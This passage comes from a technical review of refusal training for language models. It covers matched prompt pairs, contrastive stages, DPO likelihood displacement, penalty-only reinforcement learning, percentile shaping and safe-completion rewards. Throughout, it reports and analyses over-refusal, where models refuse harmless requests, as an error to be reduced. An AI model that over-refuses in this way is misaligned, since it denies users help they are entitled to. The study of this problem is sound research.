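| R1-Distill | Yes | 81.0% | 28.7% | 1.44 | 19.2% |

Without the harmless prompts from the matched pairs, R1-Distill had more or less learned to refuse political prompts. Adding them corrected much of this but did not improve results on XSTest, whose prompts cover other subjects. A generalization gradient would produce this result, since a correction spreads mainly to similar prompts. A developer would probably need matched pairs for every topic where some prompts should be refused and others answered.

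Other harmless data did reduce over-refusal on XSTest. One set of 11,955 prompts used alarming words in innocent settings, such as "shoot" in a competitive game. Ten of its 18 prompt types match the ten in XSTest, so part of the improvement may come from training on prompts similar to the test's. Replacing externally written answers to general harmless prompts with the model's own checked answers also cut over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2%, although the prompts were nearly identical. The KL loss uses these answers only as text on which to compare the new model with the old, not as examples to imitate. The model's own answers may work better because they cover more of the behavior worth preserving.

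### Limits of the political experiment

The main weakness is a missing control. Adding the harmless halves adds about 5,000 harmless political prompts, but no run added the same number of *unmatched* ones. The improvement could therefore come from training on harmless political prompts at all, rather than from the matching.

The held-out pairs came from an earlier set of prompts but the same pair generator, so any shortcut in the training pairs probably works on the test too. In both pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print, one prompt is a question and the other is an instruction. One of the questions is about the aftermath of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened. A test that only counts refusals gives the same score to a model that corrects this mistake and one that invents an answer. WildGuard also filtered the training refusals as well as grading the test.

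Several conditions are imperfectly matched. When the researchers replaced the external answers, they changed both who wrote the answers and whether anything checked them. The data sets for the different recovery methods aren't matched prompt by prompt. Most runs used one random seed. A second seed changed over-refusal by up to 6.5 percentage points on the held-out prompts and 8 points on XSTest. These changes are far smaller than the effect of the harmless halves, but large enough to make small differences meaningless. All the results concern one topic, on which many developers would draw the boundary elsewhere.

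### Separating the prompts before refusal training

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (ICLR 2026) uses harmful and harmless prompts in a different way. The researchers first measured how strongly training on one prompt affects another, using a matrix version of the gradient dot product from the previous section. The similarity between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts stayed high throughout ordinary refusal training, so refusal kept spreading from one group to the other. To counter this, they added a short contrastive stage before refusal training, in which the model learns to represent the two groups differently.

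The training set for this stage has 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 toxic ones from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. The loss acts on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each prompt, at a middle layer. For each prompt, it is

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{p} e^{16\,[0.75-s_p]_+^2}\;\sum_{n} e^{16\,[s_n-0.25]_+^2}\Big)$$

where $s_p$ is the cosine similarity to another prompt in the same group, $s_n$ is the similarity to a prompt in the other group, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The loss pulls prompts in the same group together until their similarity reaches 0.75 and pushes prompts in different groups apart until it falls to 0.25. Most of the effort goes to the prompts that the model confuses most. Two prompts from different groups with a similarity of 0.9 contribute an exponent of 6.76, compared with 0.36 for two with a similarity of 0.4.

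The contrastive stage uses only a label for each prompt, with no responses or rewards, so a behavior analyst wouldn't call it discrimination training. The prompts also aren't matched by topic, and because the harmful and harmless ones come from different datasets, the model could partly separate them by style. The stage takes less than a minute and changes only the layers up to the middle one. Ordinary refusal training follows, with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals.

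*Discern Truth from Falsehood* includes a proof that less similar activations lead to less similar gradients, but the proof has an error. It shows that one quantity is at most $b$ and that $b$ is at least $c$, then concludes that the quantity is at most $c$, which doesn't follow. The resulting bound on this nonnegative quantity can even be negative. The gradient similarity between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts fell substantially after the contrastive stage, and this direct measurement is better evidence than the proof.

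The most informative baselines are refusal training alone and refusal training with the same 250 XSTest prompts added as ordinary examples with answers. Training on these prompts makes XSTest an unfair test, so the table uses two other sets of harmless prompts.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench answered | PHTest answered | Safe responses to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusals only | 72% | 75% | 72% |
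| | XSTest prompts added | 69% | 75% | 77% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 83% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals only | 34% | 80% | 95% |
| | XSTest prompts added | 53% | 83% | 95% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals only | 59% | 85% | 93% |
| | XSTest prompts added | 59% | 85% | 91% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 85% | 90% | 91% |

The contrastive stage reduced over-refusal on both sets with little or no loss of safety, so the model probably learned more than a difference in style between two datasets. The gains are less consistent over the other two baselines, SCANS and Surgical, which adjust a trained model's activations while it runs. SCANS did slightly better than the new method on OR-Bench for two of the models but was less safe on both, and Surgical matched the new method on OR-Bench for Qwen2.5-7B. A drawback of the contrastive stage is that,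 for the two larger models, a judge model preferred the resulting answers to those of the refusals-only model in only about 46% of comparisons.

### Prompts and feedback are separate choices

These studies change both the prompts and the feedback. López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless prompts and gave them a different loss from the harmful ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, the baseline with added XSTest prompts comes closer to comparing feedback alone, because it uses the same harmless prompts as the contrastive stage. But those prompts made up about 1% of the baseline's training data and half of each contrastive batch, and the contrastive stage had 500 extra toxic prompts. If over-refusal falls in such a study, a developer can't tell whether to write different prompts or give different feedback.

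The choice of prompts matters by itself. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, fine-tuned the same model in the same way on three sets of 2,400 examples. After training on harmful prompts only, the model gave unsafe responses to 2.1% of harmful prompts and refused 56.5% of harmless ones. These rates were 27.4% and 18.1% after training only on harmless prompts that looked harmful, and 4.4% and 27.7% after training on a mixture. All three sets consisted of demonstrations, so the form of feedback can't explain the differences.

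Feedback also matters when the prompts stay the same. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models on 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety prompts, using either plain demonstrations or demonstrations that began with reasoning about whether the request was safe. Adding the reasoning cut over-refusal on XSTest from 59.6% to 42.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 36.0% to 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B and from 62.4% to 24.0% for Qwen3-8B. Attacks on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, also succeeded less often on all three. However, Nguyen and colleagues counted over-refusals by searching for stock phrases, which a model that explains itself may use less often. They also tried a form of preference training, but on different prompts, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. The wording of demonstrations can also affect over-refusal. In *Refuse without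 Refusal* (2026), adding an explicit refusal statement only to responses to requests containing a word such as "kill" made models refuse more harmless prompts with that word.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, come closest to varying both. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each harmful training prompt. For example, a request to steal documents from a locked filing cabinet became one to retrieve them "legally and securely". They then used 248 of these matched prompts as the harmless training data, in place of about 22,000 general ones. They trained models with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning, a rule checked whether each response was harmful, which is close to hard rejection. The table shows the results for a version of Llama 3 without safety training.

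| Feedback | Harmless prompts | Ordinary requests refused (Koala) | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 5.0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Demonstrations | General | 57.2% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Demonstrations | Matched | 21.1% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | General | 6.7% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Matched | 4.4% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

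On the hard OR-Bench prompts, which are closest to the boundary, training on matched prompts reduced refusals by about 41 percentage points with either kind of feedback, while changing the feedback made a difference of about 2 points at most. The feedback mattered more on ordinary requests, but reinforcement learning still wasn't clearly better, because it refused fewer harmful requests. With matched prompts, its $d'$ was slightly higher than that of demonstrations when the harmless prompts came from Koala (2.4 against 2.2) and much lower when they came from OR-Bench (0.5 against 1.2).

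Xue and colleagues also ran something like the control missing from *Safety for Whom?*. When they loosened the match by dropping one or more details from the harmless prompts, refusal of ordinary requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and then 60.3%. This supports the idea that the closeness of the match matters, not just the presence of harmless prompts. But the size of the benefit is doubtful, because their model trained with demonstrations and general prompts was strangely bad, refusing 96% of grade-school math problems. With a similar mixture of data, the Llama model in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* still answered 59% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Pairs like the one about the filing cabinet could also teach a model to answer whenever a request contains the word "legally", which anyone can add.

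### What pairs can show about feedback

Matched pairs are useful for comparing kinds of feedback because researchers can use them to measure both errors, answering harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, at the same place on the boundary. For a fair comparison, researchers would train copies of one model on identical pairs and vary only the feedback, much as Yuan and colleagues built two models that differed only in their safety training. Training more copies on unmatched prompts would show whether the best kind of feedback depends on whether the prompts are matched.

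The harmless half of a matched pair probably affects the model differently under each kind of feedback, even when the prompts are the same. A demonstration teaches the model to answer the harmless prompt from the first step. The KL loss has no effect until refusal starts to spread to that prompt. Reinforcement learning on sampled responses needs groups that contain both refusals and answers. With eight responses to a harmless prompt, about 15% of groups are mixed if the model refuses 2% of the time, and about 94% if it refuses 30% of the time. Under hard rejection, the harmless half may therefore correct over-refusal mainly after it has become common.

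The pairs in these studies can't show whether scores should depend on severity, because each prompt has one correct decision, to answer or to refuse, and the tests measure only that decision. To study near misses like the one about car thieves, researchers would also need matched *responses*, such as a general overview and the same overview with one detail that should have been left out.

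## What penalizing a rejected response does to a model

The probabilities a language model assigns to all possible responses sum to one, so a penalty that makes one response less likely must make others more likely. Most of the lost probability goes to the other responses that were already most likely. A trainer who penalizes a near miss usually wants it to go to the best permitted answer, but the penalty doesn't specify which answer that is.

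### One training step on three responses

Suppose a model can give only three responses to the question about car thieves. It refuses flatly with probability 0.70, gives the permitted overview with probability 0.25, and gives the near miss, which adds how to set up the equipment, with probability 0.05. Each response has its own raw score, or logit, $z_i$, which training can change without affecting the other two. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

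$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The trainer penalizes the near miss by taking a gradient step that lowers its log probability. A step of size one lowers the near miss's logit by 0.95, which is one minus its probability, and raises each other response's logit by that response's probability, so the refusal's logit rises by 0.70 and the overview's by only 0.25. Training on a demonstration of the overview instead raises the overview's logit by 0.75 and lowers the refusal's by 0.70 and the near miss's by 0.05.

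| Update | Flat refusal | Permitted overview | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Penalize the near miss | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Penalize it a second time | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| Demonstrate the overview | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Penalize and demonstrate together | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The penalty removes most of the near miss's probability, and all of the gain goes to the refusal. The refusal rises by 11 percentage points, 4 from the near miss and 7 from the overview, so the model refuses more and helps less although nobody rewarded a refusal. A second penalty takes another 7 points from the overview, even though the near miss has almost no probability left to lose. If full instructions had held the 0.70 probability instead of a refusal, the same penalty would have made the full instructions more likely.

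The demonstration more than doubles the probability of the overview, and almost all of the increase comes from the refusal. The probability of the near miss doesn't change. Combining the demonstration with the penalty removes the near miss and nearly doubles the probability of the overview. The refusal stays at 0.50 because the two changes to its logit cancel.

These figures apply when the trainer picks the response to penalize. In reinforcement learning on sampled responses, the near miss comes up in about one sample in twenty, so the average penalty is a twentieth as strong and barely changes the probabilities.

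### When responses share weights

Real responses don't have independent logits. The overview and the near miss share most of their text, so a weight change that affects one also affects the other. Suppose 80% of any change to one's logit carries over to the other's, while the refusal's logit stays independent of both.

| Update | Flat refusal | Permitted overview | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize the near miss | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
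| Demonstrate the overview | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Penalize and demonstrate together | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The penalty now lowers the probability of the overview much more, and the demonstration nearly doubles the probability of the near miss. These two effects mostly cancel, for the same reason that the shared topic cancels in matched prompts, leaving a small net change in the right direction.

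The change also affects the model's responses to other prompts, because the same weights produce them all. This is how refusals spread to harmless requests, even when a model learns only from demonstrations.

### The loss in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) penalizes and demonstrates at the same time. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

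$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training began. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since then, and the second does the same for the rejected one. Their difference, multiplied by $\beta$, is the margin. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the margin into the predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen response, and the outer logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high. At the start both ratios are 1, so the margin is zero and the predicted probability is 50%.

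The formula comes from ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best model under that objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Rafailov and colleagues solved this for $r$, which gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so the model's own probabilities can be used in place of a reward model.

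Each update moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

where $m$ is the margin. The bracket is the combined update from the tables above. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weakens it as the margin grows, from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 at a margin of 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

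The loss can fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) recorded this in a small model, GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 preference pairs. Over 1,000 passes through the data, the average log-probability fell from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected responses and from −247.2 to −308.3 for the chosen ones. A developer would normally use far fewer passes, but the average for the chosen responses had already dropped to −280.5 after 100.

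### Teaching refusal and getting less of it

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the chosen response's probability. It is benign if the probability goes to an equally good response, such as a rewording, and they call it catastrophic if the probability goes to a much worse one. They produced both kinds using one prompt and one-word answers.

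In one set of experiments, prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained were harmless variants such as a lowercase "yes."

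With independent logits, a combined step always makes the chosen response more likely. Razin and colleagues trace cases where it becomes less likely to the vectors a model uses to represent words. The update favors words whose vectors align with the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so the subtraction can remove most of the negative meaning and leave a direction that aligns with the vector for "Yes."

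For longer responses, they derived a measure of how similar the chosen and rejected responses are to the model. It uses the hidden embeddings, the vectors from which the model predicts each next token. If $H^+$ is the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

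The first term reflects how strongly penalizing the rejected response lowers the chosen one, and the second reflects how strongly pushing up the chosen response raises it. The car-thief example shows what happens when the first term is larger. Suppose the near miss is longer than the overview, so that a unit push on the near miss moves its own logit by 2, and a unit push on either response moves the other's logit by 1.2. In a combined step, the overview's logit gains 1 from its own push and loses 1.2 to the penalty. The overview's probability falls from 0.25 to 0.22, the near miss's falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and the refusal's rises to 0.76. This is progress by DPO's standard, because the overview is now nine times as likely as the near miss, up from five times.

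Razin and colleagues tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs, with the level of similarity varying between groups. The higher a group's score, the more probability the chosen responses lost. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses gained probability. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the responses and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict the losses.

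Their refusal experiment used DPO to try to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one. After training on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

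For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly penalized one refusal in favor of another. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have the highest similarity scores. Training on either type of pair alone also lowered refusal rates.

This is a strong result about a common situation, since developers often continue to train models that already refuse. It also shows that a penalty doesn't always lead to over-refusal. In the first example, the model's most likely alternative was a refusal, whereas here the penalty fell on refusals themselves. The experiment measured only unsafe prompts, so it doesn't show whether the model's refusals of harmless prompts changed.

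### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) prove that penalizing an option in a simple softmax classifier lowers its probability and raises that of whichever other option was most likely. Less likely options tend to lose probability too, and they lose more when the penalized option was already improbable. They call this the squeezing effect.

The flat refusal in the first table is the option that gains. The near miss had a probability of only 0.05, but penalizing it still shifted the balance between the other two. This happens because a penalized response with probability $\pi$ loses $1-\pi$ from its logit, and the other logits gain the same total amount, divided in proportion to their probabilities. Penalizing an improbable response therefore raises the other logits by nearly the maximum total, with the largest shares going to the most probable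 responses.

Ren and Sutherland looked for this in language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses and of several rewordings. All of these fell during DPO, while the average log-probability of the model's own top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63. The model became more confident in what it already preferred, which isn't necessarily good and may explain why models trained this way sometimes repeat phrases.

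Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO penalizes them. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose the resulting answers over those of the ordinary method 69% of the time, and Claude chose them 60% of the time. This would be an odd way to train refusals, since it means teaching the model to write prohibited answers and then trying to undo that.

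Sampling rejected responses from the model itself is a safer way to avoid improbable ones, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason why DPO on a model's own responses often works better. But Razin and colleagues sampled both responses from the model before training, and refusals still fell sharply. Sampling reduces the squeezing of improbable responses, but it doesn't make the two responses less alike.

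A single update is also a poor guide to a whole training run, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They checked whether the reward and penalty parts of updates at earlier points in training made the final model's answers more or less likely. On prompts from a different dataset, DPO's penalties at first made those answers less likely and later made them more likely. Yet removing the early penalties lowered the model's win rate. Penalties that seem counterproductive can still keep the reward part of the update from going too far.

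### Reasoning models trained only on their mistakes

The strongest case for penalties comes from mathematics. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested reward and penalty separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They had models write eight answers to each of 7,500 math problems. They trained one copy of each model only on its right answers, with a reward of +1, and another only on its wrong answers, with a reward of −1. They measured the share of test problems that each copy solved at least once in a given number of tries. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

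| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Penalties, with rewards at one tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model trained only by penalizing wrong answers did about as well on one try as a model trained with both penalties and rewards. It also kept the variety in its answers, whereas a model trained only on rewards could no longer solve some problems that the untrained model solved within 256 tries. The AIME figures are less reliable because the test has only 30 problems. The gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

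Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the same arithmetic as in the first table. Penalizing a wrong token moves its probability to the other tokens according to the probabilities they already had, and a model that is good at mathematics usually has a sensible alternative among them. The penalties also stop once the model stops making mistakes, which limits the damage.

Whether the same update preserves variety, as it does here, or destroys it, as in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, depends largely on how likely the penalized response was. If the trainer penalizes the flat refusal in the car-thief example instead of the near miss, the refusal's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.58 and the overview's rises from 0.25 to 0.36. Penalizing a likely response evens out the probabilities, whereas penalizing an unlikely one makes them more uneven. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) observed both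 effects in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Stronger penalties made the model's output more varied when applied to likely tokens and less varied when applied to unlikely ones. Models trained on their own samples mostly receive penalties on likely tokens.

Training with penalties alone does not always work, though. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of it, and they tested only Qwen models. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models. Penalties alone improved results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but less than combining them with rewards. They made results worse on a distilled reasoning model, and Qwen3-8B-Base eventually produced garbled text as probability kept shifting from sensible tokens to irrelevant ones. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a Qwen and a Llama model on mathematics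 and logic puzzles. Training on wrong answers alone helped mainly where a model was already good at the task. It failed on unfamiliar tasks, where ordinary reinforcement learning still worked.

Training with rewards alone can also fail. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), some models trained without negative feedback collapsed into trivial, minimal-length answers. Others, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, avoided the collapse, but their answers gradually got shorter. In refusal training, a flat refusal is an obvious trivial answer of this kind.

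### Choosing what to penalize, and how hard

These results suggest that a penalty works best when the model gives the penalized response often and its next most likely response is acceptable. Over-refusal probably meets both conditions in a model that answered the question well before its safety training, so penalizing the refusal shifts probability back to that answer. A rare near miss in a model that mostly refuses meets neither condition. In that case, the trainer gains more by demonstrating the overview first and penalizing the near miss only if it persists or, as in the second table, becomes more common.

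The best direct evidence on refusals supports data filtering. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores. They adjusted the scores for length because the raw score tends to be high when the rejected response is longer. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals dropped again when they kept more. The worst pairs were mostly those in which both responses refuse or both comply, so a developer might get much of the benefit just by discarding such pairs.

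Filtering is a bad fit for graded correction, however. In the car-thief example, the pair that would best teach the boundary is the overview and the same overview with one detail too many. A filter of this kind would probably discard that pair because the two responses are so similar. Such pairs do have an advantage when the responses match word for word up to the forbidden detail, because the shared opening then cancels exactly out of the DPO loss and training acts only on what follows. Whether that is enough to prevent displacement is an open question.

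Instead of filtering out pairs, the trainer can keep them all and add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. This penalizes the model if that response becomes less likely, regardless of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the added loss prevented the fall in refusals but raised them less than filtering did. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, separated the two halves of DPO. Their push toward the refusal stays at full strength, while the penalty on the harmful answer fades as that answer becomes unlikely. In DPO, both fade once the gap is wide, even if the refusal is still improbable. The separated version resisted most attacks better than DPO.

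The evidence for smaller penalties is mixed. In the first example, combining the demonstration with a penalty at one fifth of full strength leaves the overview at 0.56 and the near miss at 0.04. The full penalty gives 0.49 and 0.01, so the weaker one protects helpfulness but removes few near misses. In mathematics, Tang and colleagues got their best results with penalties twice as heavy as rewards. Wang and colleagues varied the weight during training. For DPO, they gradually moved the emphasis from rewards to penalties, and for reinforcement learning, they tried weakening or strengthening the penalties at different times. These versions beat the standard methods on every model and task they tested, with three runs each. Their results suggest that the timing of a penalty matters as well as its size, but none of their tasks involved refusals.

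Other remedies limit what the penalty affects. *ACPO* (2026) treats the two responses asymmetrically in models that process images, so that most of the pressure falls on the rejected one. The chosen response held steady under ACPO but declined under DPO after about 1,000 steps. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term meant to keep the pair's total probability constant, so that any probability the rejected response loses goes to the chosen one. *ResRL* (2026), designed for reasoning, confines the penalty to directions that right answers don't share. This is the closest fit for a near miss, where most of the text is fine and only one detail should be removed. Published tests of these methods have so far measured refusal rates, attack success, win rates or math scores, but not how often a model gives the best permitted answer to a boundary prompt.

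## Scaling reward to the severity of a violation

A developer who wants a model to give the permitted overview of car theft rather than a flat refusal can score each response by how close it comes to that overview. Animal trainers do much the same when they shape behavior. Choosing the criterion, the standard a response must meet to earn food, is the difficult part. If the trainer raises it in large, occasional steps, the animal suddenly earns much less food after each one and may stop responding before it improves. A developer also has to choose a criterion, and must deal with the risk that a response partway to the goal breaks the policy, a problem animal trainers rarely face.

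### A criterion that moves with the learner

Percentile schedules replace the trainer's judgment with a formula. Galbicka, in *Shaping in the 21st century*, recommended them for applied work because they standardize training across trainers and learners while adapting to what each learner already does. The trainer compares each new response with the last $m$ responses and reinforces it if it beats at least $k$ of them, where

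$$k = (m+1)(1-w)$$

and $w$ is the share of responses the trainer wants to reinforce. The last $m$ responses divide the scale into $m+1$ intervals. If the animal's behavior is steady, its next response is equally likely to fall into any of these intervals, and $k$ of them lie below the criterion. The chance of reinforcement is therefore $1 - k/(m+1)$, which equals $w$. With $m = 9$ and $w = 0.5$, $k$ is 5, so the animal has to beat five of its last nine responses, which it does half the time. As the animal improves, so do the nine responses it has to beat.

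Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers used this formula with 30 rats in *Response acquisition* (1993). In each trial, a rat pressed the left lever any number of times, then pressed the right lever to end the trial. At first, food followed a third of the trials whatever the rat did, and the rats averaged about three left presses per trial. The experimenters then set a target of 12 left presses and a $w$ of 0.33. They compared each trial's run of left presses with the runs from the last 24 trials that were on the same side of the target. With 12 such runs, the formula gives 13 × 0.67 = 8.71, which they rounded to 9, so a run earned food if it was closer to the target than nine of the twelve. Within about 20 sessions, the average run grew to just over ten presses.

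The rats gained nothing overall from this change. About a third of the trials still earned food, each pellet took more presses, and most rats earned fewer pellets per minute. Even so, 29 of the 30 came to make runs near the target. They apparently learned from which runs brought food, not from their total food. REINFORCE likewise learns only from differences between scores.

Rats whose early runs varied more tended to reach half the target sooner, but they did not reliably reach three quarters of it sooner.

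Graded feedback can work even when the learner has no other guidance. In *Percentile schedules to shape touchscreen response locations in cynomolgus macaques* (2026), monkeys learned to touch a screen nearer to or farther from an invisible target, guided only by reinforcement. A model that learns a policy from scores alone is in a similar position, though a developer can also give it the written policy.

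### Ranks within a group of samples

Reinforcement learning on groups of responses also uses a relative criterion, but it compares each response with others sampled at the same time instead of with the learner's past behavior. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes MC-GRPO, which uses the group's median score as the baseline. With graded scores, a response becomes more probable if it ranks in the upper half of its group, which is very close to a percentile schedule with $w = 0.5$. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) lets the developer choose another cutoff, $K$, which corresponds to $1 - w$.

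Hard rejection removes most of the benefit. If every score is 0 or 1, the median is usually one of those two numbers, and responses that score the median have no effect. When most responses to a prompt fail, the model therefore learns only from the few successes, and when most pass, it learns only from the failures.

Animals and models differ when all the responses are equally good. Galbicka and colleagues gave food at random on a third of such trials, so a rat that always made the same run still got fed and kept working. Under GRPO, equal scores produce no update, but the model still generates as many samples as the developer asks for.

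A purer use of ranks comes from Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*. Their method gives the best response in a group of $G$ an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them:

$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the response's rank. Their reason for discarding the scores themselves is that developers usually train reward models on comparisons, so a reward model is better at telling which of two responses is better than at telling by how much. In their tests on summarization and chat, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, GOPO reached the reward that GRPO ended with in fewer steps. None of the tasks involved refusals, where the distance between two responses can matter a great deal. A slight overstep and a full set of instructions may be neighbors in rank.

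Any comparison within a group can also reward a violation because the other responses are worse. Suppose a model's four responses all break the policy and score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for safety. Their mean is 0.325, so the mildest violation gets a push of +0.375. In shaping this is intentional, but *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a fault. It uses the group's mean as the baseline only when the mean is above a minimum acceptable score, and otherwise uses the minimum. With the minimum set at 1, the four pushes become −0.3, −0.6, −0.8 and −1, so every violation becomes less likely and the more severe ones are penalized more.

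Garg and colleagues trained models to judge solutions to math and coding problems. Models trained on coding with their method did better at math than models trained with GRPO, and those trained on math did better at coding. This is encouraging evidence of generalization, but refusals may be different. If all four responses lose probability, it shifts to whatever else the model was likely to write, which could be a flat refusal. Rewarding the mildest violation instead moves the model toward the permitted answer, but also trains a response that the developer later has to remove. A pigeon trainer removes early approximations by no longer reinforcing them. A rising group average does this automatically, provided the permitted answer scores higher than the violation.

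### OpenAI's safe-completion training

Developers had moved beyond pass-or-fail scores for refusals before 2025. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 Rule-Based Rewards method breaks a policy into clauses and gives finer feedback on each. For the car-thief question, one clause might cover naming equipment and another the steps for using it. Yuan and colleagues published safe-completion training in August 2025, and OpenAI used it for GPT-5. Safe-completion training combines safety and helpfulness in one reward score, whereas earlier methods treated safety as a separate task.

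Two requests to o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, illustrate the problem. One asks, in technical language, for the current, battery, wire length and resistance needed to ignite a small amount of pyrogen, a material common in fireworks. The other begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance" and asks for the same information. The model answered the first in full, with a parts list, and flatly refused the second. It had judged the user's apparent intent, although the danger lay in the answer. GPT-5, given the technical version, declined to provide specifications, pointed to fire-safety standards and licensed professionals, and offered a circuit model without numbers.

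Three parts of the training changed, including the policy on illicit behavior. The old policy had the model refuse any prompt that sought advice for wrongdoing or too closely resembled such a request. The new policy applies to the response, and the test is whether it would make a harmful act materially easier. Procedures, troubleshooting and sensitive data count against a response, while general information usually doesn't.

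The demonstrations also changed. Earlier ones taught the model to choose between complying and refusing, while the new ones teach three kinds of response. The model answers directly when a request is harmless. When the policy restricts the subject but doesn't forbid it, the model gives a "safe completion", a high-level answer without operational detail. When it can't safely help even in part, it refuses, briefly explains why, and suggests alternatives.

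Finally, reinforcement learning uses a new reward. One reward model gives each response a safety score $s$ between 0, for a severe or definite violation, and 1, for full compliance. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1. A response can earn a high $h$ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering good alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal. Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer, and the reward is their product:

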